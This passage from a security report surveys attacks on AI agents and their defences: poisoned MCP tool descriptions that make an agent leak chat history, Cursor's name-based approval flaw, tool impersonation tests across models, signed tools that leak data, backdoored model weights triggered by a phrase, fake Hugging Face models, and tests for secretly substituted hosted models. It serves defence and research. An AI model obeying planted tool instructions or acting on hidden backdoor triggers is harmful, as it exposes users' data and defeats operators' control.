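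Users rarely see tool descriptions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a demonstration in which the description of a "Fact of the Day" tool made an agent leak a user's entire WhatsApp history. It also cites a study of 177,436 tools, in which the share that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

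Acharya and Gupta treat rollback and changes after approval as separate attacks. A client can't apply TUF's rule against lower version numbers to a tool's definition, because the definition has no version number. None of the three security benchmarks Acharya and Gupta compared fully tested for either attack.

### Approval tied to a name

In 2025 the code editor Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server once and then remembered only the approved entry's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* how an attacker could exploit this flaw, which they named MCPoison.

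A Cursor project can contain a settings file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Collaborators share this file through the project's code repository. An attacker with access to the repository could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command but keep the name. Cursor ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again. Researchers used this in a demonstration to gain lasting remote access to the colleague's computer.

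According to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the flaw affected version 1.2.4 and earlier. The attacker needed permission to change the repository or a way to edit files on the victim's computer. A malicious coworker would have that permission, as would anyone who had stolen a coworker's account.

The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

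The repair covers the settings file, but an entry may contain only a web address, and the owner of that address can change the tools it provides. A client could catch some of these changes by hashing every tool definition when the user approves it and asking for approval again if the hash changes. The table shows which changes each method would catch, inferred from what the method compares.

| What changes | Approval of a name | Approval of the exact settings entry | Approval of the definition's hash |
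|---|---|---|---|
| The command or address in the settings | Missed | Caught | Missed if the new server sends the same definition |
| The tool's description or schema | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The code behind an unchanged definition | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If the server runs on the operator's own computer, the operator can also pin the hash of its package to catch new code, but with a remote server the operator has no package to hash. Hashing definitions has the same drawback as tying a skill's approval to its hash, because the user is asked about every corrected typo.

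A skill can have the same weakness by design. Air Security's did, because it relied on an outside page. If the invoice skill told agents to download and follow new instructions from the company's website every four hours, someone who took over the website could control every agent with the skill within four hours without changing the approved folder.

### The July 2026 specification

A new version of the Model Context Protocol specification came out on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The main change was to remove sessions, so that each request stands alone and companies can spread traffic over many servers. Some of the other changes affect how clients learn that a tool has changed.

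A server's list of tools may still change over time and may depend on the user's permissions, but it must no longer vary between connections. A server that follows this rule will therefore show a reviewer the same list it shows any other user with the same permissions, but a hostile server can ignore the rule.

Clients can also subscribe to notices that the list has changed. In the specification's diagram, the client fetches the new list after a notice, with no approval step. A client's developers can add an approval step, and Cursor's fix shows that this is practical for settings files.

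Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds a required value that sets how many milliseconds a client may treat a list as fresh. The value resembles the expiry date on TUF's timestamp file, but McCaffrey (2026), who proposed it, intended it to support caching. When a TUF timestamp expires, the client stops, and an attacker can't extend the date without the signing key. The MCP value has no signature of its own, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* lets clients ignore it. It can spare an honest client repeated fetches of the same list, but it doesn't protect against a freeze attack.

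The new version also tightens the rules for logging in to servers. For example, a client must not use credentials from one login service with another. This protects the user's account, but an attacker who controls the server can still change its tools.

### Signing each request

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, add signatures to the requests an agent makes, rather than to the definitions it receives. Their system turns each request into a manifest M = (Mᵤ, Mₘ, τ). Mᵤ holds the details the user can see, such as the task. Mₘ holds the name of the tool, its inputs and the access it needs, and τ is a timestamp. The request then goes through these checks:

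1. The system writes the manifest in a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't affect its hash.
2. It checks the manifest against the operator's rules. The tool and the access must be on the permitted list, the timestamp must fall within a set window, and Mᵤ must be consistent with Mₘ. If any check fails, the system rejects the request.
3. A hardware security module, a device built to keep keys from leaving it, signs the hash.
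4. A verifier checks the signature before the tool runs.
5. The system adds the accepted manifest to an append-only log that outside auditors can check.

The log is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Changing an old entry changes the root. If the log holds 50,000 manifests, an auditor needs only about 16 hashes to confirm that it includes a particular manifest. But auditors must keep copies of earlier roots, or the log's owner could rewrite the whole tree without anyone noticing.

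Jamshidi and colleagues put an upper limit on the probability of a successful attack:

P(attack) ≤ 2^(−λ) + ε/T + 2^(−κ)

The term 2^(−λ) covers forged signatures, and 2^(−κ) covers undetected changes to a manifest or the log. The middle term covers the reuse of old manifests, where T is the window length and ε is the uncertainty from inaccurate clocks and network delays. With λ = κ = 128, T = 300 seconds and ε = 3 seconds, the cryptographic terms are about 3 × 10^(−39) each and the middle term is 1%, so nearly all the risk comes from timing.

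The middle term counts only manifests that an attacker reuses after their window has closed, so it falls as the window gets longer. This decrease is misleading because a longer window gives the attacker more time to reuse a manifest that is still valid. To prevent such reuse, the verifier also has to remember which manifests it has accepted.

In tests with deliberately invalid manifests, the full system wrongly accepted 0.8%. Removing signatures raised this to 18.7%, and removing the freshness check cut detection of reused manifests from 99.1% to 22.8%. The 0.8% is far higher than the cryptographic terms would allow, so the remaining errors probably came from the timing and policy checks or from how the system was built.

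The limit on P(attack) assumes that nobody can extract the signing key. Jamshidi and colleagues also exclude insiders, hostile verification servers, compromised auditors and full compromise of the system running the model. They suggest threshold signatures as one defense against these threats.

TUF's designers, by contrast, assumed that attackers would get at least one key, and divided the signing power so that no single online key could authorize malicious software. In the manifest tests, one key accounted for over 80% of the signatures at the largest workload. About a fifth of verifications failed, many of them because the verifier received key revocations late. A TUF client partly avoids this problem by fetching the current list of keys at the start of every update.

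An attacker can also misuse a key without copying it out of the hardware, as happened at Red Hat. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) points out that the hardware can't distinguish a request that reflects the operator's intentions from one caused by an instruction hidden in a document. A hostile tool description could also cause such a request, and the system would sign it if it satisfied the operator's rules.

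### The right name from the wrong server

Under TUF, a client looks up a file's name in signed metadata, so an outsider can't claim the name "invoice skill". MCP has no equivalent for an agent connected to several servers. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, and two servers may give themselves the same name. The specification recommends that clients distinguish between tools with the same name, for example by adding a server identifier to each tool's name.

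Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how often models choose a tool from the wrong server. They connected a client to a legitimate server with a tool called "data_fetch_and_store" and to an attacker's server with a competing tool. The attacker could not alter the client, the model or the legitimate server.

The researchers varied three features of the attacker's tool. Its name was either unrelated or identical to the legitimate tool's name. Its description was unrelated, copied, or rewritten with claims such as "enterprise-approved". Its schema either accepted the task's inputs or required different ones. They tested all twelve combinations on five models, using ten differently worded requests, each repeated five times.

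The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's tool in five of the twelve combinations. The figures in brackets show how often the model asked the user for clarification instead.

| Attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Same name only | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (20%) | 2% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
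| Same name and description, wrong inputs | 0% (22%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (46%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Same name and description, suitable inputs | 6% (94%) | 100% (0%) | 84% (16%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Different name, "approved" description, suitable inputs | 0% (22%) | 50% (0%) | 42% (56%) | 4% (0%) | 20% (0%) |

Copying only a tool's name rarely worked. When the attacker's tool also had the same description and accepted the right inputs, three models chose it every time, even in the half of requests that stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

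The two tools looked almost the same to the models in that case, so random choice would have picked the attacker's tool about half the time. Something else must have favoured that tool, possibly its position in the list. The 100% figures may therefore depend on how the client arranged the tools, but any method of choosing between two indistinguishable tools will sometimes pick the wrong one.

The last row shows that an attacker doesn't need to copy the name. The result depended partly on which unrelated name the attacker used. GPT-5.4 chose the attacker's tool in 4% of trials with the single unrelated name in the table, but in 25% on average across five such names.

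Adding more hostile tools had mixed effects. When the attacker's tool had the same name, an unrelated description and suitable inputs, Qwen3.7 Max chose it in 40% of trials. With ten hostile tools, that rate rose to 100%, while DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 28% to zero.

When the tools looked alike, Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which one to use. This is safer than guessing, but the user can answer only if the client shows which server offers each tool. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend tying every tool to a verified provider, for example with signed definitions and identifiers that a server can't choose for itself. The operator could then restrict invoice tasks to the invoice company's server.

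These percentages come from one task in a laboratory, so they don't show how often agents make this mistake in practice. The attack also requires the attacker's server to be connected to the client already. An operator who controls which servers an agent may add can prevent much of this problem before the model has to choose.

### A signed tool that leaks through a permitted address

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built tools that leak private data even when the operator has connected to the right server and pinned its package, and the server contacts only internet addresses the operator has listed. Each tool has a valid signature and does its advertised job, but its code also contains a hidden routine that leaks the data. The signature covers this routine along with the rest of the code, and pinning the version keeps the routine in place.

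One of these tools reads scanned documents and sends some pages to an outside text-recognition service, which is allowed to receive finance documents but not personnel records. The agent first uses the tool on a salary sheet and later on an invoice. The hidden routine stores the salary sheet and adds it to the request that sends the invoice. A rule about addresses doesn't block the request because it goes to a permitted address. A tool can also leak within a single call if the agent gives it both documents.

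Aun and colleagues tested this tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's open-source program for restricting MCP servers. In its strongest configuration, MCPGuard blocked every attempt to send data to an unlisted address. The tool still leaked data through the permitted address in all three trials, and under all seven of MCPGuard's configurations. They don't consider this a fault in MCPGuard, because it is meant to control where a program may connect, not which documents the program sends there.

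They had a language model write 91 more malicious tools. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that contacted the attacker's own address but none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

Inspecting the tools beforehand would have missed many of the malicious releases. The researchers wrote 52 of these by hand and disguised the code. An automated scan then flagged only one, and a trial run of three calls flagged 28. Some of the hidden routines activated only after several calls or when a document contained a particular marker.

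### Disposable copies that see only permitted data

Aun and colleagues propose limiting what data the tool's code can access, whether or not the code is malicious. They call this germline execution, after the biological theory that organisms don't pass changes acquired during their lives to their offspring. A clean process loads the tool but never receives user data. For each call, the system makes temporary copies of this process, gives each copy only the data it may use, and destroys the copies afterwards.

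The operator gives each document x a set of labels, ℓ(x), and each recipient d a set of labels it may receive, c(d). A document may go to a recipient only if ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d), meaning the recipient's set includes all of the document's labels. In the example, the invoice is labeled "finance" and the salary sheet is labeled "hr". The text-recognition service may receive only "finance", while the agent may receive both.

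Suppose the agent calls the tool with both documents. A trusted program called the broker controls all traffic between the tool and the outside world, and handles the call as follows:

1. The broker groups the recipients by what they may see. The service may see the invoice and the agent may see both documents, so the call needs two copies.
2. Before making a copy, the broker checks that the clean process has no second thread, no open channel that could carry data between copies, and no writable memory in common with another process. If a check fails, it refuses to run the tool.
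3. The first copy receives the invoice, along with the name of the salary sheet but not its contents. The broker forwards this copy's requests to the service, records the replies and then destroys the copy.
4. The second copy receives both documents. The broker never forwards its requests to the service. If a request matches one from the first copy, the broker returns the recorded reply. If it differs, the broker returns a placeholder and records the mismatch.
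5. The second copy returns its result to the agent, labelled according to everything the copy has seen. The broker then destroys this copy too.

The hidden routine may run in both copies, but it can't leak the salary sheet, because the only copy that can reach the service doesn't have the sheet.

Some tools need to keep data between calls, such as a login token. The broker stores this data in separate compartments according to who may see it. A new version of a tool starts with empty compartments, so a malicious update can't read what the previous version saved.

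The broker uses the list of addresses in the tool's signed manifest to decide how many copies to make, before any copy reads the documents. If it waited to see which addresses the tool contacted, the tool could leak information by making or withholding a request. In one test, a tool leaked a 64-bit secret this way, one bit per call, but it leaked nothing when the broker used the manifest's list.

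Aun and colleagues ran 51 attacks three times each, for 153 runs. They planted random markers in the private data and checked whether any reached an unauthorized recipient. Each of the first four setups in the table includes the protections of the one above it.

| Setup | Runs with a detected leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| Labels on the tool's replies | 108 | 70.6% |
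| Limits on files and addresses | 51 | 33.3% |
| New process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with a single copy that sees everything | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

Much of the improvement comes from starting a new process for every call, which stops a tool from keeping the salary sheet between calls. Some leaks remain, so the broker also has to separate data within a call.

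The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, so the zero doesn't show how the system would do against attacks they didn't think of. A proof also supports the defence by showing that, under the stated assumptions, the contents of a forbidden document can't affect the requests a recipient gets, whatever the tool's code does.

The protection adds little delay when one copy is enough, as it was for 31 of the 33 calls in a normal session. These calls took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. Copies run one after another, so a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds, barely faster than the 103 milliseconds for a new process. An agent that chose its own tool calls completed all seven test tasks, with a median time of 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other setups.

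Existing tools can often run without changes. Aun and colleagues made 780 calls to four official MCP servers, and every result matched the unprotected server's, except the time reported by a clock tool. However, a tool that keeps information only in its own memory loses it between calls, so its developer has to adapt it to use the broker's compartments.

### What the copies don't protect

The proof assumes that the operating system, the broker and the operator's labels are correct. If someone labels the salary sheet "finance", the broker will let the tool send it to the text-recognition service. The labels also have to be outside the agent's control, because the agent could otherwise remove the protection by relabeling a document to get a task done.

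The proof treats document names and the inputs the agent writes as public. If the agent types an employee's salary into an input field instead of passing the salary sheet as a labelled document, every copy receives the salary.

Timing is another exception. A copy that has seen the salary sheet might signal the sheet's contents to another copy through small delays. Running the copies one at a time reduced the rate of this channel from 38–48 bits per second to at most 0.61. At that rate, leaking a 128-bit key would take about three and a half minutes.

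The broker can't copy a tool that runs on someone else's server, so it has to assume that any reply may contain everything the server was ever allowed to see, and label the reply accordingly. In a test with a remote tool, this labeling prevented a leak of two markers. But with a non-malicious version of the tool, it also blocked three public posts, while ordinary labels blocked one. The operator therefore has to choose between tighter control over a locally installed tool and the convenience of one the provider runs.

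A malicious tool can also stay installed without anyone noticing. When two copies send different requests, the broker can repeat the call to check whether the forbidden document caused the difference, which gives the operator evidence against the tool. But most calls need only one copy, so the broker has nothing to compare. In those calls the hidden routine leaks nothing, but it also goes undetected.

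The labels control where private data goes, but a harmful request may contain none. If a tool has permission to delete files from a storage service, germline execution won't stop it from deleting the wrong ones. The operator needs separate limits on actions, such as requiring a person to confirm each deletion.

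## Model updates: signed weights and hosted models that change

An agent's model can change as easily as a remote tool, and a new model affects everything the agent does. An operator who downloads the weights can hash the files and keep them, but one who calls a model on someone else's servers can check only its name and its answers.

### Signing a model's files

A downloaded model is a folder whose largest files hold the weights. Smaller files hold settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has developed a format for signing the whole folder. The publisher's program hashes every file and signs a list of the hashes. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, a company certificate or an ordinary key.

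According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the package page for OpenSSF's signing tool, the client first checks the signature on the list of file hashes, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also specify the expected signer.

Suppose the invoice company releases a model with three files: config.json, tokenizer.json and model.safetensors, which holds the weights. The table shows what the check would detect, as inferred from how it works.

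| What the client receives | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Version 2 with one number changed in the weights | Fails, because the hash of the weights file doesn't match |
| Version 2's weights with version 1's tokenizer | Fails, because one signature covers all three hashes |
| Version 2 with an added script, loader.py | Fails if the client rejects files that aren't on the list |
| Three malicious files with a stranger's signature | Fails if the client names the expected signer |
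| All of version 1 with its original signature | Passes, even after version 2 has come out |
| Version 2 with a harmful behaviour learned in training | Passes |

Accepting version 1 in the fifth row leaves the client open to a rollback attack, which the company could prevent by distributing the model through TUF.

The last row is harder to fix. Suppose an attacker adds examples to the company's training data that teach the model to approve any invoice containing a certain phrase. The company then signs the weights without knowing. A reviewer could read such a rule in a skill's instructions, but the weights don't contain it as text. Testing reveals it only if a test invoice contains the phrase. An independent rebuild would have exposed the TanStack malware, but here it would mean training the model again, and the same data would probably teach it the same rule.

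The developers of the signing tool plan to let publishers include the model card, a description of the model and its intended uses, in the signed statement. Users could then check who wrote the description, but not whether it is true.

### Pinning a revision

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, keeps each model in a repository with a version history. A client that requests a model by name normally gets the newest revision, and the publisher can add a new one at any time. The client can instead pin a revision by requesting its hash.

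OpenSSF considers signing especially important for models because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. NVIDIA began signing the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue in March 2025, but Hugging Face doesn't require publishers to sign. It can mark a revision as verified if the publisher signed it with a registered key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes another option, which is to host an OpenSSF signature next to the model. The client then has to know to expect a signature, because an attacker can leave it out.

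### Impersonation and abandoned names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version on Hugging Face, under the account Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script, loader.py, that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The fake card included instructions to download the repository and run a start-up file.

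The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads, according to Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026). HiddenLayer thought the download count was probably inflated, so it doesn't show how many people ran the script. Hugging Face disabled the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

As with ClawHavoc, the malware was in the installation steps. An agent asked to set up a privacy filter could have followed them as readily as a person. If OpenAI had signed the genuine release, a client that required OpenAI's signature would have refused the copy, but a user who found the model on the trending list might not have known to require that signature.

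An attacker can also take over a name that was once genuine. Programs usually fetch a model by author and model name, such as "InvoiceCo/reader". Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* explains that when an author deletes their Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again. An attacker who does so can create a model at the old address, and programs that still use it will download the attacker's files. SecurityWeek adds that the same can happen when an owner moves a model to a new account name. Unit 42 told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem, but said it remained a threat to anyone who fetches models by name alone.

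Pinning a revision protects against this attack. Unless the attacker uploads the original files again, their repository doesn't contain the pinned revision and the download fails. The operator should also keep a copy of the model, because the original may no longer be available anywhere.

### What the name of a hosted model promises

Providers of hosted models often offer both dated versions and aliases. For example, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and "gpt-4o" was an alias that OpenAI moved from one dated version to the next. An agent that uses an alias gets a new model whenever the provider moves the alias. If the agent uses a dated version instead, it keeps that version until the provider retires it. Requests then fail, so the operator has to test a replacement before the retirement date.

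A dated model name looks like a pinned version, but the client has no hash to check. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no practical way to confirm that a provider is still serving the same model. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced the change in its public changelog, but an agent that didn't read it would have kept sending requests to the old name.

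A model's behaviour can also change by accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Detecting that a hosted model has changed

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a test for such changes. It sends the model the letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages from different times. In laboratory trials it could detect a single additional step of training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

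The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses clients send requests to, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. One hosting company, Nebius AI, told them that it makes changes regularly but wouldn't discuss specific ones. The test works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

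*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the text it returns. The method sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. Most prompts then always produce the same first token, but a few produce either of two tokens because the model gives them almost equal probability. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one of them still appears.

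Three samples from one such prompt aren't enough to establish a change, because if the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. The researchers therefore used five prompts where they could find that many, and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they detected changes, including Together AI's redirection, on 8 of 53 endpoints.

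Neither test shows what caused an alarm. New hardware or a revised system prompt can trigger one even if the weights stay the same. After an alarm, the operator can rerun the agent's own safety and performance tests, which are too expensive to run every hour.

### Checking whether it is the right model

To check whether a provider serves the model it advertises, an auditor needs a genuine reference to compare it with. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares a model's continuations of 25 short Wikipedia passages, sampled about ten times each, with text from the published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models, such as ones stored with less precise numbers to save memory. The paper also reports that 11 of the 31 commercial endpoints it tested for Meta's Llama models differed from Meta's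 weights.

A dishonest provider can avoid detection by substituting another model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a provider that used a compressed model for 20% of requests. The detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

Newer tests need fewer or simpler requests. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five questions with a fixed set of answers, such as picking a number or a colour. Models have different favourites, even when asked to choose at random. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. For each question j, a standard chi-squared test gives a value pⱼ, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two endpoints behave identically. The auditor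 combines the five values:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(1/2 − pⱼ)]

p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

This formula gives most weight to the smallest values. If four questions provide no evidence (pⱼ = 0.5) and one has pⱼ = 0.0001, T is about 637 and p is about 0.0005. The auditor rejects the provider's claim if p is at most 0.05, so one revealing question is enough to reject it.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. In a closer study of four advertised models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct in over 99.5% of audits, and each audit cost less than five cents. But harmless changes in settings also triggered it. The test flagged a genuine DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time when the provider added an instruction such as answering in lowercase.

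*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both partial substitution and differences in settings, but its test works only for models with public weights. The auditor runs the genuine model and scores how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. A change in settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for the overall shift. It then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above the model's normal level. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, more than seven such answers out of 200 triggered an alarm.

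| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text from the genuine model | About 250 | 5% by design | Median of 77.4% for altered models |
| Miao and colleagues | A trusted endpoint | 250 | 5% by design, if settings match | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models when every answer is substituted |
| Mei and colleagues | The genuine weights | 200 | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of answers are substituted |

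An operator who ran a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year. After an alarm, the operator should therefore run a second test before shutting down the agent.

Mei and colleagues found that the hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When 10% of short answers came from Qwen3.6-27B instead of Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate was 33% or 42%, depending on who hosted the older model. When the older model ran on its developer's own platform and answers were longer, the rate never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of the answers came from that model. A provider that secretly sends some requests to an older release may therefore escape notice.

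A provider can also recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary requests.

The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three resellers, and 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google but about 37% through the resellers. The paper treats a failed check as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of which model was running or of the reseller's intent.

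Buying access from the model's developer avoids resellers. But if the model is secret, the auditor has no independent copy to compare with the developer's endpoint, so the operator can only check whether the endpoint still behaves as it did before.

### Proof from the hardware

Some processors can produce stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the server's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hashes with a key from the manufacturer. The client checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. With this process, called attestation, the client relies on the hardware's manufacturer instead of the provider.

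Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model running on one NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by less than 3%, although the first token of each answer took 16% longer. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%.

Clients can use attestation only if the provider offers it, publishes the expected hashes, and uses serving software that outsiders can inspect. A developer could publish a model's hash without releasing its weights. Clients could then confirm that the model hasn't changed since yesterday, which no statistical test can guarantee.

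### When an older model is the better choice

TUF's rollback rule assumes that the newest signed metadata describes what clients should run. But an operator may have good reasons to prefer an older version of a model. Suppose version 3 of the invoice model is better at ignoring instructions hidden in documents, but misreads dates that version 2 read correctly. Going back to version 2 restores the tested behaviour, but also makes the model more likely to follow hidden instructions.

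Developers can't easily change one of a model's behaviours without affecting others. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, their test detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia passages. A safety update may likewise affect unrelated tasks, so the operator has to repeat all the agent's tests, not just those for the repaired flaw.

Staying on an old model has the same effect as a freeze attack if the new one fixes a serious weakness, but the operator chose to stay and can set a date to review that decision. As with an installer's settings, the operator should prevent the agent from changing the model setting, or the agent could switch back to an older model with weaker safeguards.

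| How the agent gets its model | Who decides when it changes | Whether the operator can go back |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, pinned by hash | The operator | Yes, with a saved copy |
| Hosted model, dated version | The operator until retirement, if the provider keeps its promise | Only to versions the provider still offers |
| Hosted model, alias | The provider | Only to versions the provider still offers |

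### A withdrawal that no client could refuse

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). One was Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

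Commentators disagreed about the reason for the withdrawal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes it to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration's long dispute with Anthropic mattered more, though it also supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models.

For 19 days, an agent that depended on Fable 5 had to use another model or stop working. Naming an exact version didn't help, because Anthropic could no longer serve it. A client of a hosted model has no installed copy to keep using, whereas a TUF client keeps the software it already has even under a freeze attack. An operator with downloaded weights would still have had the files, although a government could make it illegal to use them.

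Operators may not be able to predict the next withdrawal. In August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for advanced models but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An operator can prepare by testing the agent with a second model, preferably from another provider or with weights the operator has already downloaded. The operator also has to decide which permissions the agent keeps after the switch, since the replacement may be less capable or easier to mislead.

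## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system in which coding agents edit their own code and pass the changes on to later versions. The name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real agents, so the system tests each change on programming tasks instead (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). "Darwin" refers to how the system keeps many variants and creates new ones from them.

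The agents change only their harness, which includes their tools, prompts and working procedures. The language model stays the same. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole.

### One cycle

Each cycle produces a new agent in five steps:

1. A fixed outer program chooses a parent from the archive, which holds all the agents kept so far.
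2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. It then proposes one general improvement, such as a tool that replaces a few words in a file instead of the whole file.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code. The result is the child.
4. The outer program tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the best agents then get another 140.
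5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The outer program discards the rest, which on the harder benchmark was about half of all children.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

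An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. A solves 50% of its tasks and has no children, so its weight is 0.5. B also solves 50% but has four children, so its weight is 0.1. C solves 20% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.05. Their chances are roughly 77%, 15% and 7%.

Weak agents keep a small chance of being selected for further modification because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's lineage included two such drops in score.

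### Results in 2025 and 2026

On SWE-bench Verified, the harder benchmark, agents must fix real problems in open-source Python projects. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the sampled tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with the original agent writing every change, so improved agents never edited themselves. It still reached 39% on SWE-bench, so most of the gain didn't depend on agents becoming better at self-modification. When the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, it reached just 23%.

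Successors in 2026 have scored much higher. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents more evidence for each edit, such as the record of another agent's attempt at the same task. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, their system improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform, reached 73.3% from the same starting point. On Polyglot, the Mendel system improved from 50.8% to about 93%, and its harness reached 96.9% with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

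Better models explain much of the difference from 2025, since the Mendel system's first agent scored 68.3% before it had edited anything. Self-modification may also be a poor use of computing power. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on another benchmark in which self-modified harnesses didn't consistently beat simpler methods that used the same budget to search for solutions to each task.

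### The researchers' safeguards

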